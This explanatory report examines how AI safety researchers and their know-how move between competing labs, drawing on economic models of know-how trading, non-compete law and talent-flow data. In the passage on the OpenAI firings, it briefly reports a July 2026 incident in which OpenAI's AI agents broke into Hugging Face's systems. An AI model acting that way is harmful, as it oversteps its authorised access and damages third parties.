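# How AI safety researchers move and share knowledge between competing labs, and what this does to the field

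## Who the safety researchers are and how people and know-how move between labs

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work at the companies that build the most capable systems, and those companies compete hard for customers, money and staff. The researchers are a small community. They change employers often, many know one another socially, and some learn of a rival's results before publication. These moves and contacts may spread good safety practice, but they may also spread commercial secrets, which would give companies a reason to keep their safety staff quiet.

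### Where safety researchers work

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), and all three employ safety staff alongside the people who build and sell the models. Safety teams can be short-lived. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has broken up three: the superalignment team, the AGI readiness team and, in 2026, the preparedness team, which was meant to anticipate severe dangers from the company's own models.

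Outside the labs, non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center do safety research without a model of their own to sell. METR, also a non-profit, is an independent evaluator, which tests the labs' models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Governments employ safety researchers too, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute. People move between all these types of organisation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his move from a philanthropic funder to an AI lab. After almost seven years of work on questions such as how soon powerful AI might arrive, he left to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude.

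Training programmes bring many of these people together before they have settled anywhere. MATS, which may be the largest, pairs fellows with experienced mentors for a 12-week research project and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Since late 2021, its mentors have come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK institute, among others. MATS says it has supported over 500 researchers and that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, though these figures come from a text meant to attract applicants. Through the programme, a researcher at one lab may spend a summer teaching someone who then takes a job at a competitor.

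The field is young. A 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei set much of its early technical agenda. Amodei later founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees (Expansión, *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo*, 2026). The British government set up its AI safety institute in 2023.

### What safety research covers, and where it overlaps with capabilities research

Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and safeguards (barriers against misuse). Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper.

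*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a rough idea of what safety researchers work on. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) and 11% about safety evaluations. The count is now over two years old and leaves out unpublished work.

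Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety*, argue that the field includes any project aimed at preventing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also document that people in the field often reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Counts of safety researchers can therefore differ a good deal depending on the definition used.

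The boundary with capabilities research is a bigger problem for studying how knowledge flows, because some work falls on both sides of it. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version, a project of its alignment team. First, contractors write good answers to sample requests, and a language model learns to imitate them. Contractors then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. Finally, the developers tune the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

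Raters preferred answers from a model trained with feedback that had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained without feedback. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. However, bias did not improve, and when the researchers told a model to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions.

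A company would want reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) even if it cared nothing for safety. By 2026 every leading lab was using it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Safety researchers still argue about whether the early work on RLHF did more to make models safe or to speed up the commercial race. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the related problem that a safety test may be measuring capability if its scores rise whenever models become more capable in general. When researchers who know how to do RLHF well move to another lab, the same knowledge can help that lab make its models safer and build a better product.

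### Five routes between labs

Know-how is knowledge of how to get something to work, whether or not anyone has written it down. It can reach a rival lab in five ways.

1. A person changes employer. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the team behind the 2022 RLHF paper, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reports. The number of people who make such a move between two employers in a given period is the talent flow. Some contracts contain a non-compete, a term that bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time.
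2. People talk privately. Economists use the name informal know-how trading for the exchange of useful unpublished knowledge between employees of rival firms, without a contract and in expectation of return. Secrecy norms, the shared expectations about what one may tell to whom, set its limits.
3. A lab publishes a paper, perhaps after a publication embargo, a period during which it holds the finished paper back.
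4. Two labs make a formal agreement, for example to test each other's models.
5. Someone steals files. The usual target is a trade secret: information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Real cases mix the routes. When the RLHF paper appeared in March 2022, two of its authors had already left: a footnote places Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center. The paper gave everyone the method, but two other organisations already had a person who had seen the work from inside. A lawsuit that Apple has brought against OpenAI sits somewhere between hiring, talk and theft. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. (The dispute is not about safety staff.)

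The discussion below focuses mainly on job moves and private conversations. These routes are the most poorly documented and the best suited to sharing knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Tacit knowledge, and why a leaver takes it along

Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly through working together. *Hivemind* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on it: "we can know more than we can tell". Everyday examples in the paper include the reasons behind a design decision, rules of thumb, and awareness of past failures.

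Suppose, for example, that a lab spends weeks and a lot of computing on a training run that fails. The eventual paper describes the run that worked, but the people who watched the failure know which choice caused it, how early the signs appeared, and whether the idea was bad or just badly executed. A rival without any of those people may well repeat the failure.

Something similar seems to have happened with a method for training AI agents. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck Shlegeris suggests that OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. This is one well-connected outsider's belief about what insiders knew. A researcher can tell a friend over lunch that a method didn't work, but the judgement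 about why it didn't work and what might work instead is much harder to pass on. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes the most coveted researchers as bringing this kind of judgement about which ideas to pursue, along with experience of running enormous experiments, on top of anything in papers or code.

Employees who leave a lab lose access to its code but keep the judgement they developed there. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains that tacit knowledge comes from personal experience and resides in the person who had that experience. If a colleague at the new lab proposes a run that failed at the old one, the researcher can say nothing about the earlier attempt, but an honest opinion of the proposal will still draw on it, and so will a decision to work on something else. Because no files have moved, this transfer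 of knowledge looks to outsiders like good taste in research.

Not everything a researcher knows soon spreads to colleagues at a new lab. According to *Hivemind*, most tacit knowledge goes unshared even within a single company, because people are busy and do not know which colleagues could use it. Learning it usually takes time working beside someone who has it. A job move therefore gives the new employer a chance to acquire know-how, and talent-flow figures count these moves, not how much know-how is passed on.

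### The central tension

A spillover is a benefit that an organisation gets from another's knowledge without paying for it. Companies normally try to limit spillovers to rivals, but they have a reason to share safety knowledge, because a dangerous failure at one lab can hurt people who never used its products and damage the reputation of other labs. If one lab finds a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its developers, the public is better off when every lab uses it.

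The people who hold this knowledge also hold commercial secrets, and the two are often hard to separate. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing work that makes systems both safer and more capable can put a company at a disadvantage. They add that the risks of openness vary by subject. Interpretability results are fairly unproblematic to publish, but details of some defences against misuse could help an attacker get round them.

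Shlegeris gives a case where outside safety researchers and, presumably, competitors would want nearly the same information. In Shlegeris's view, the most important thing insiders know and outsiders don't is how labs do alignment training on their current models. For example, very little is public about how frontier labs carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Shlegeris also reports that contacts from the safety community usually share only what their employer would approve of, while other researchers occasionally reveal what sounds like important proprietary information. This is the experience of one person with friends in the safety community, but it is some evidence against the idea that safety staff leak more than others at a lab.

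In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said publicly that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

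The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Managers told Korbak he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". METR is an evaluator, not a competitor. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, denies leaking intellectual property and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI has not made public what information it believes was at issue, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The case does show that a lab and its own safety staff can disagree completely about where legitimate sharing ends, even when sharing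 is part of the job.

### The kinds of evidence

Nobody keeps a record of what researchers tell one another, and there is little direct evidence of private sharing. Most of the available numbers cover AI staff in general rather than safety staff. The evidence comes from several sources, each useful for different questions.

- Economic theory and studies of earlier industries give reasons why employees of rival firms would trade know-how, and conditions under which they would stop.
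- Employment records can show how many people move, and in which direction, but not what they bring with them.
- With case histories it is possible to follow one researcher's work from one lab to the next, though the moves that attract attention are rarely typical.
- Insiders' accounts are the nearest thing to direct evidence of private talk. They come from people with friends to protect and, often, shares in one of the companies.
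- Fieldwork, in which a researcher interviews or observes the community, can bring out its secrecy norms. Co-authorship data show who works with whom, and so how strong homophily is: the share of ties that join people of the same group.
- Contracts, court rulings and publication rules establish what employees may not do, which is some way from establishing what they do.
- Formal cooperation between labs shows how much rivals will share when their managers and lawyers have agreed to it.
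- Staffing counts give an idea of how much of the world's safety expertise sits inside a few companies.

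## Theory and evidence from earlier industries

### Know-how trading among steel engineers

The idea that employees of rival firms swap useful secrets, and that their employers gain by it, owes a lot to a 1980s study of American steel minimills by Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT. Minimills melt scrap in an electric furnace instead of making steel from ore. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988), the book version of a 1987 article, describes interviews with managers at 11 of the roughly 40 American producers: the four largest, six drawn at random, and one that the others had pointed out as unusual. The first ten all traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment.

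A trade usually began with a phone call. An engineer with a problem rang someone at a rival firm, often a person they had met at a conference. The engineer who took the call judged how much the answer mattered to their own firm. If the information was vital, they refused. If it was merely useful, and the caller seemed able to return the favour one day, they answered as well as they could. Nobody kept a record of these favours, but callers felt obliged to return them.

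Most of this know-how was useful but not vital. One maker of waferboard, a material similar to plywood, had a machine that kept jamming. Competitors had solved the problem by regulating the moisture in the wood, and they told the firm so when it asked. Without their help, the firm could have kept clearing the machine by hand, or found the solution itself with some time and money.

Quanex, the exception among the steel firms, allowed no plant visits and traded know-how with nobody. Its managers thought they had nothing to learn from the minimills, and said that secrecy was normal among their real competitors, the makers of specialty steels. Von Hippel's pilot interviews in other industries were also mixed. Trading seemed widespread in aerospace but rare or absent among powdered-metals firms. In some industries, engineers traded without their managers' clear approval.

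These were small samples. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested the idea on a larger one with a postal survey of technical managers at minimills and specialty steel companies. Of the 294 who sent usable replies, 83% had given information to a colleague at another steel firm in the past year. Half the questionnaires asked about the last request the manager had granted and half about the last one refused, so Schrader could compare the two. Managers helped more readily when they expected help in return and when the requesting side had good technical knowledge. They helped less readily when the firms competed directly or the information mattered a lot to their own firm. Even so, 29.4% of the transfers went to a likely competitor.

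Friendship made no measurable difference to the decision, though it may well determine whom people contact. Schrader concluded that managers trade information rather than simply leak it. This conclusion reflects well on the managers and relies on their own reports, and someone who had given a friend valuable information for nothing might not admit it in a questionnaire.

### The payoff model

Von Hippel explains the trading with a simple model. Two rival firms each hold one item of know-how that the other lacks. Let R be the value of an item to any firm that has it, and ΔR the extra value of holding it alone. There are four possible results for a firm:

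- Both firms share. Each has two items and neither is exclusive, so each gets 2R.
- Neither shares. Each keeps its own item to itself and gets R + ΔR.
- The firm takes without giving. It has the rival's item as well as its own, which is still exclusive, and gets 2R + ΔR.
- The firm gives without receiving. It has only its own item, which the rival now has too, and gets R.

As an illustration, suppose R = 10 and ΔR = 4. If its rival shares, a firm gets 24 by keeping quiet and 20 by sharing. If its rival keeps quiet, the firm gets 14 by keeping quiet and 10 by sharing. Two firms that meet only once therefore both keep quiet and get 14 each, although they could have had 20 each by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

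Repeated dealing can change the answer. Suppose that a firm which takes without giving never gets help again. Cheating brings it 4 extra now, but from the next round on it gets 14 instead of 20, a loss of 6 each time. How much those losses count depends on δ, the weight the firm puts on the next round compared with the present one. (The weight covers both the firm's patience and the chance that the two will deal again at all.) Added up over all future rounds, the losses are worth 6δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 4 when δ is at least 0.4. For any values with ΔR below R, the same steps give

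(R − ΔR) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ ΔR, and so δ ≥ ΔR/R.

As ΔR rises towards R, the firms must care more about the future to keep sharing. Once ΔR exceeds R, trust no longer helps, because both firms do better by keeping quiet. With R = 10 and ΔR = 15, each firm gets 20 if both share and 25 if neither does, so they would choose secrecy even if they could sign a binding agreement to share.

ΔR can also change from month to month. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again after the award. *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, an earlier working paper (von Hippel, 1986), describes a similar case from the oil industry. Geologists at competing companies swapped data on a piece of land that was going to auction for drilling rights. They stopped a few weeks before the auction, when a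 rival no longer had time to collect the data for itself. If AI labs behave the same way, their researchers would probably talk less in the weeks before a major model release and more freely afterwards.

### Safety techniques and training secrets

The model's results differ greatly between kinds of AI know-how. This table, which again uses invented figures, compares a safety technique that gives a lab little commercial advantage with a training secret that gives it a large one.

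| | Safety technique | Training secret |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 10 |
| ΔR | 1 | 30 |
| Both share | 20 each | 20 each |
| Neither shares | 11 each | 40 each |
| Takes without giving | 21 | 50 |
| Gives without receiving | 10 | 10 |
| Weight on the future needed for sharing | 0.1 | none is enough |

A better test for whether a model is deceiving its developers might belong in the left-hand column, since few customers would choose a product because of it. A way to halve the cost of training belongs in the right-hand column. A technique's place depends on how much a lab gains by being the only one to have it, whether or not it is called safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made products much better, so its ΔR was probably large when it was new.

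For some safety knowledge, ΔR may even be negative. Von Hippel mentions that rival chemical companies shared what they knew about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. If an accident at one company leads regulators to act against all of them, each is worse off when a rival lacks the information. If ΔR is −2, a firm whose rival shares gets 18 by keeping quiet and 20 by sharing. The dilemma then disappears, and sharing is the better choice even in a single encounter.

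Schrader's survey offers mild support. Managers passed on information more readily when it concerned matters on which steel firms hardly compete, such as maintenance or compliance with environmental and safety rules. The result became statistically significant only after Schrader filled in some missing answers with estimates.

The model leaves out everyone except the two firms. Let E be the gain to outsiders each time another lab adopts a technique. Labs have a reason to share when R > ΔR, but society gains whenever R + E > ΔR. With R = 10, ΔR = 15 and E = 8, each lab would lose 5 by sharing, while outsiders would gain 8 for each lab that adopts the technique. The labs therefore won't share, even though sharing would produce a net gain of 3 per lab. E can also be negative. If a technique makes models more dangerous, a trade that benefits both labs may harm everyone else.

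It also treats each firm as a single player, but in practice individual employees answer competitors' questions. One minimill learned how to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production people explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Von Hippel suggests that engineers' interests need not clash with their firms'. An engineer may help people at other companies partly in the hope of a job offer, but will be careful with vital secrets because nobody wants to hire someone who betrays an employer. This seems reasonable for steel. Schrader warns that it may not hold in industries where people change jobs often and it is hard to link an employee's work to the firm's results. AI labs clearly meet the first condition. Their employees often own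 shares, which gives them a reason to protect the company, but a safety researcher may also care a good deal about E. In the example above, that researcher would want to share the technique and the lab would not, so disputes about the limits of sharing are likely to arise in such cases.

In the 1986 paper, von Hippel notes that some market leaders, including IBM in computers and Kraft in cheese, seemed to suppress know-how trading by their employees, while smaller producers were more relaxed. A leader may think it has nothing to learn. It also loses more of its relative advantage in an even swap, because being one secret ahead counts for less once every firm knows more. The leading steel minimills did trade, but they picked partners who knew as much as they did. By this reasoning, a lab that believes it is well ahead will be the least willing to discuss whatever keeps it ahead.

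### Silicon Valley and Route 128

Employees who change jobs take know-how with them, even when their old firm is owed nothing in return. AnnaLee Saxenian's comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, is the best-known argument that this helps an industry. *Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996) reports that the two had roughly equal technology employment in 1975. By 1990 Silicon Valley firms had created some 150,000 new technology jobs, three times as many as firms along Route 128. Land and labour cost more in California and tax rates were about the same, so lower costs can't explain the gap.

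Saxenian's explanation, supported by more than a hundred interviews in *Regional Advantage*, is that the regions organised work differently. Californian engineers moved from firm to firm and talked across company lines. Companies in Massachusetts expected loyalty, kept secrets and made as much as they could in-house.

She also compares pairs of companies. Apollo, near Boston, pioneered the engineering workstation in 1980 and by most accounts had a better product than its Californian rival Sun, which started two years later. Apollo's whole management team had come from one older local company, and its machines were incompatible with everyone else's. Sun used a widely available operating system and published its specifications. Apollo fell behind in 1987, and by the time Hewlett-Packard bought it in 1989 it was fourth in the industry, while Sun led with over $3 billion in sales. But Sun's open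 standards might have won even if no engineers had changed jobs. The regions also made different products. Boston depended heavily on minicomputers, and a region will lose jobs when demand for its main product falls, even if its engineers talk freely with each other.

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the legal scholar Ronald Gilson accepts that mobility mattered and argues that it arose because California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce non-competes. California's ban dates from the 1870s, when the state was assembling a legal code from Spanish, Mexican and English traditions, and was not designed for technology companies. A century later, staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year. The ban also covers AI labs in the state today.

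Gilson's argument is structured much like the prisoner's dilemma. Every employer would like to hire freely from its rivals while using noncompete agreements to keep its own staff. If they all use these agreements, none can hire freely from the others. A ban stops every firm from using them, and all of them may end up better off.

Gilson compared only two regions, at a time when there was little data on how often people changed jobs. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which fits Gilson's account. But outside computing, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, although the same ban applied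 to them. The ban seems to allow job-hopping in industries that already have a reason for it, and to have little effect elsewhere.

Job-hopping is also useful, according to the same paper, because it lets people and money move quickly to a firm that comes up with a better design. An industry could gain a lot from this even if workers took no secrets with them.

Michigan provides better evidence of the law's effect than the contrast between Boston and California, because its lawmakers were not reacting to anything inventors had done. In 1985 the state repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while reforming its competition law. In a 2009 study, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors before and after the change. Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers than inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes.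 The drop was sharpest for people whose skills were specific to their firm or who worked in a narrow technical field. Many safety researchers are narrow specialists, so enforceable non-competes might restrict their movement between labs more than that of other AI staff.

### Following knowledge through patents

Many researchers have used patents to trace how knowledge moves with people, because a patent names its inventors and cites the earlier patents it builds on. In 1999, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut published a study of citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that in some regions, especially Silicon Valley, later patents that cited an invention tended to come from nearby. They also tracked the careers of patent holders and found that engineers' moves between firms helped explain this local spread.

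Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu asked in 2003 when a firm learns most from a new recruit. They followed engineers who had left American semiconductor companies for foreign ones, and checked whether the new employer's patents began to build on the old employer's. This was more likely when the hiring firm was less committed to its existing approach, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. If this carries over to AI, a lab with a large interpretability team would learn less from hiring an interpretability researcher than a lab with no such team would.

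Patent data misses much of what matters here. Companies do not patent the knowledge they most want to hide, because a patent has to describe the invention. They also do not patent failed training runs or a good sense of which experiments to try. Patent data records an engineer's move only if the engineer filed patents at both firms, which leaves out people who rarely patent. Lawyers and patent examiners add many of the citations, so a citation does not prove that the inventor learned from the earlier patent. For tacit knowledge in AI safety, patent studies can at most make it plausible that hiring transfers know-how, and they do not show how much.

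### AI workers and the firms that hire them

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) looks at sales rather than patents. It starts from about 460 million American job records for 2010 to 2023 and uses keywords in job titles and descriptions to identify 1.2 million AI workers, around 0.2% of the total. It then traces these workers' moves between employers and matches the hiring companies to financial data for 3,502 listed US firms.

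For each firm, they calculated a score: the average share of staff working on AI at the companies its AI recruits came from. A firm that took half its AI recruits from a company where 2% of the staff worked on AI and half from one where 4% did would score 3%. They then tested whether firms with higher scores sold more than would be expected from their materials, capital and own workforce.

Firms with higher scores did have slightly higher sales. The estimated effect is about 0.5%. Because the calculation uses logarithms, this means that a firm with twice the score would have sales about a third of one per cent higher. Earlier studies of ordinary IT workers found effects of 2% to 3%, but IT workers made up about 2% of the workforce, ten times the share of AI workers. Adjusting for this, Wang and colleagues conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as those from IT. The adjustment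 is rough because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of workers.

More surprisingly, nearly all the benefit was associated with hires from companies that ran many experiments or had flat hierarchies. The study suggests that people there learn to do a wider range of work. The finding on hierarchy is hard to interpret, because the study measures flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, and it counts 12 levels at most. A very large company will therefore score as flatter than a start-up almost automatically, so the result may partly reflect the size of the source firm.

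Better firms may also attract people from AI-intensive companies, which would make the hiring a sign of success and not its cause. To test for this, the authors used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-competes, which affect who can move but should have little to do with how good the hiring firm is. The effect remained positive, and leaving out companies based in California made little difference. However, the new estimates were larger than the original ones, and the authors rely only on their direction.

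The study is indirect evidence about frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period, so the study could include them as sources of recruits but could not measure their gains. The data also do not identify safety staff separately. Sales would be a poor measure of safety know-how, because a lab that learned from a new recruit how to prevent a disaster might not sell any more as a result.

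### Does mobility weaken the incentive to invest?

A firm that expects departing employees to take its discoveries to competitors may spend less on research. Gilson thinks mobility served Silicon Valley well, but advises other states to weigh the benefits of spillovers against the weaker incentive to innovate in the first place. The San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that a culture of mobility may make a region more innovative while disadvantaging individual firms.

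The payoff model helps to show when this is a serious problem. Suppose that R = 10 and ΔR = 4, as before, and that an item of know-how costs 12 to develop. A firm that keeps the item to itself makes 2. If a departing employee takes it to a rival and nothing comes back, the firm loses 2 and would have done better not to develop it. If the two firms trade, each has two items but has paid to develop only one, so it makes 8. In this example, leakage discourages research but trading encourages it. Schrader similarly argues that a firm that stops developing its own know-how soon has nothing to offer and loses its trading partners.

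For a safety technique with ΔR = 1, a leak does little harm to the lab that developed it, so the fear of losing staff should seldom decide whether the work gets done. The objection is stronger for training secrets and for techniques that improve both safety and the product. It also depends on whether people move in both directions. A lab that loses researchers to its rivals and hires about as many from them gets some know-how in return, but one that only loses researchers is paying to train its competitors' staff.

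## Employment records: which labs gain and lose staff

Employment records can give a rough idea of whether a lab gains more researchers from its rivals than it loses to them. The records come largely from LinkedIn and similar websites, where people list their employers and dates of employment. Investors, data companies and academics collect millions of these profiles and count the moves between employers.

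Three datasets cover AI staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, compared how well AI labs retain employees and how often engineers move between labs. Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical workers, counted arrivals and departures at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the results. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, maps moves between thousands of listed companies.

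| | SignalFire | Zeki | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Engineers (for moves) and all employees (for retention) | 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at 10 companies | People leaving AI-related jobs at listed companies |
| Period | 2023–2024 for retention | 2022 to August 2026 | 2010–2022 |
| Source | LinkedIn profiles | Public information compiled in August 2026 | About 535 million job records from the data firm Revelio Labs |
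| Method | Compares moves in each direction, and follows new staff for two years | Compares arrivals with departures | Builds a network of moves for each year |

### Moves between pairs of labs

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. In Zeki's newer figures, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

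Ratios like these are easy to misread because they don't account for the size of each lab. In an invented example, Lab A has 3,000 engineers and Lab B has 1,000, and in one year 80 engineers move from A to B and 10 move from B to A. The ratio is 8 to 1, but A has three times as many engineers who could leave. The 80 are 2.7% of A's engineers and the 10 are 1% of B's, so an engineer at A was about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an engineer at B.

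It isn't clear whether SignalFire's ratios compare rates or counts. "8 times more likely" sounds like rates, while "nearly 11:1" sounds like counts. SignalFire attributes part of the DeepMind result to the lab's larger team, which suggests counts, because a ratio of rates would already adjust for team size.

Even a ratio of rates doesn't show which lab people prefer, because it also depends on how many people each lab is hiring. Suppose A and B each lose 10% of their engineers in a year, so that 300 people leave A and 100 leave B. The industry has 3,000 openings, including 300 at A and 800 at B, which is growing fast. If everyone who leaves picks an opening at random, about 80 people will move from A to B and about 10 from B to A. This is the same 8 to 1 ratio, even though nobody prefers either lab. A real lab may be growing fast because people want to work there, but the ratio alone can't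 establish that.

The spread of know-how depends less on why people move than on how many arrive. In the example, 80 people who know A's methods join B, a lab of 1,000 engineers, and are equal to 8% of its staff. The 10 who move to A are equal to only 0.3% of its staff. Relative to its size, B has taken in 24 times as many people who know its rival's methods as A has. A ratio that exaggerates B's popularity can therefore understate how one-sided the flow of know-how is.

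SignalFire's ratios are also getting old. They appeared in May 2025, and the firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), covers the jobs people do inside six frontier labs but does not update the figures for moves between them. When several prominent researchers left Google in June 2026, The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* still quoted the 11 to 1 ratio without dating it. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, responded that Google had the deepest research bench of any AI lab. That could well be true despite the losses, because a very large lab can lose many people to a rival and still have more staff than the rival does.

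### Hires per departure

Zeki also counted how many people joined each company for every one who left. At DeepMind this ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The lab is still growing, because more people join than leave. The ratios for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are for 2025, so DeepMind's latest figure isn't strictly comparable with them.

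In *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), SignalFire calculated a similar ratio for engineers. The table's figures come from OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*.

| Company | Zeki: hires per departure | SignalFire: hires per departure, 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 |
| Google | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (all of Google) |

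The order is the same in both columns, but the two estimates for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. SignalFire's engineers include people who build ordinary software and infrastructure, whereas Zeki counts researchers and engineers in advanced roles. The periods also differ a little, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Some simple algebra helps to check the figures. Suppose a lab starts the year with N people, loses a fraction a of them, and grows by a fraction g. It must hire (a + g)N people to do this, while aN people leave, so

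hires per departure = (a + g)/a = 1 + g/a.

A high ratio of hires to departures can come from fast growth as well as from contented staff. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind since 2022. If all three lost the same 10% of their staff each year, their ratios would be about 16, 11 and 4.

The formula also suggests that SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 hires per departure at Anthropic is too low. SignalFire estimates that 80% of Anthropic's employees stay for two years, which implies that around 11% leave each year. At that ratio, Anthropic would be growing by only about a fifth a year, far below Zeki's figure of 152%, though the two figures don't cover identical populations.

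Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because SignalFire and Zeki Data keep their records private. Both companies also have a commercial interest in striking results. SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and uses the same data to help them recruit. Its *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) describes Anthropic as "in a league of its own". Zeki Data (2025) advertises its dataset as the most accurate of its kind ever created. Their figures are still evidence, but they are more credible on the direction of the flows than on their exact size.

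The percentages in Zeki's breakdown by speciality don't by themselves show whether DeepMind gained or lost specialists. Of the people who left in the past year, 19.2% specialised in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text), compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reports this as a net loss. But if DeepMind hired two people for every one who left throughout the year, then for every 100 departures it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31, so it ended the year with more of them.

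The evidence of decline is stronger in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major AI lab in any region. European researchers looking for their first job at a lab now have more alternatives to DeepMind, so more of the region's know-how will originate at other labs.

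Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that staff had recently left because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's founder adds DeepMind's tighter publication rules. None of these reasons is about safety, though Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted some top engineers. Still, the overall flow of AI staff to Anthropic is only weak evidence that they prefer its approach to safety.

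### How long people stay

Retention rates avoid the problem of growth because they follow people a lab has already hired. SignalFire looked at employees who had joined at least two years earlier and calculated what share stayed for two years. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, reports that Anthropic's retention figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan (2025) describes them as employees hired over the last two years, which would be a very different group because hardly any of them could have stayed for two years yet.

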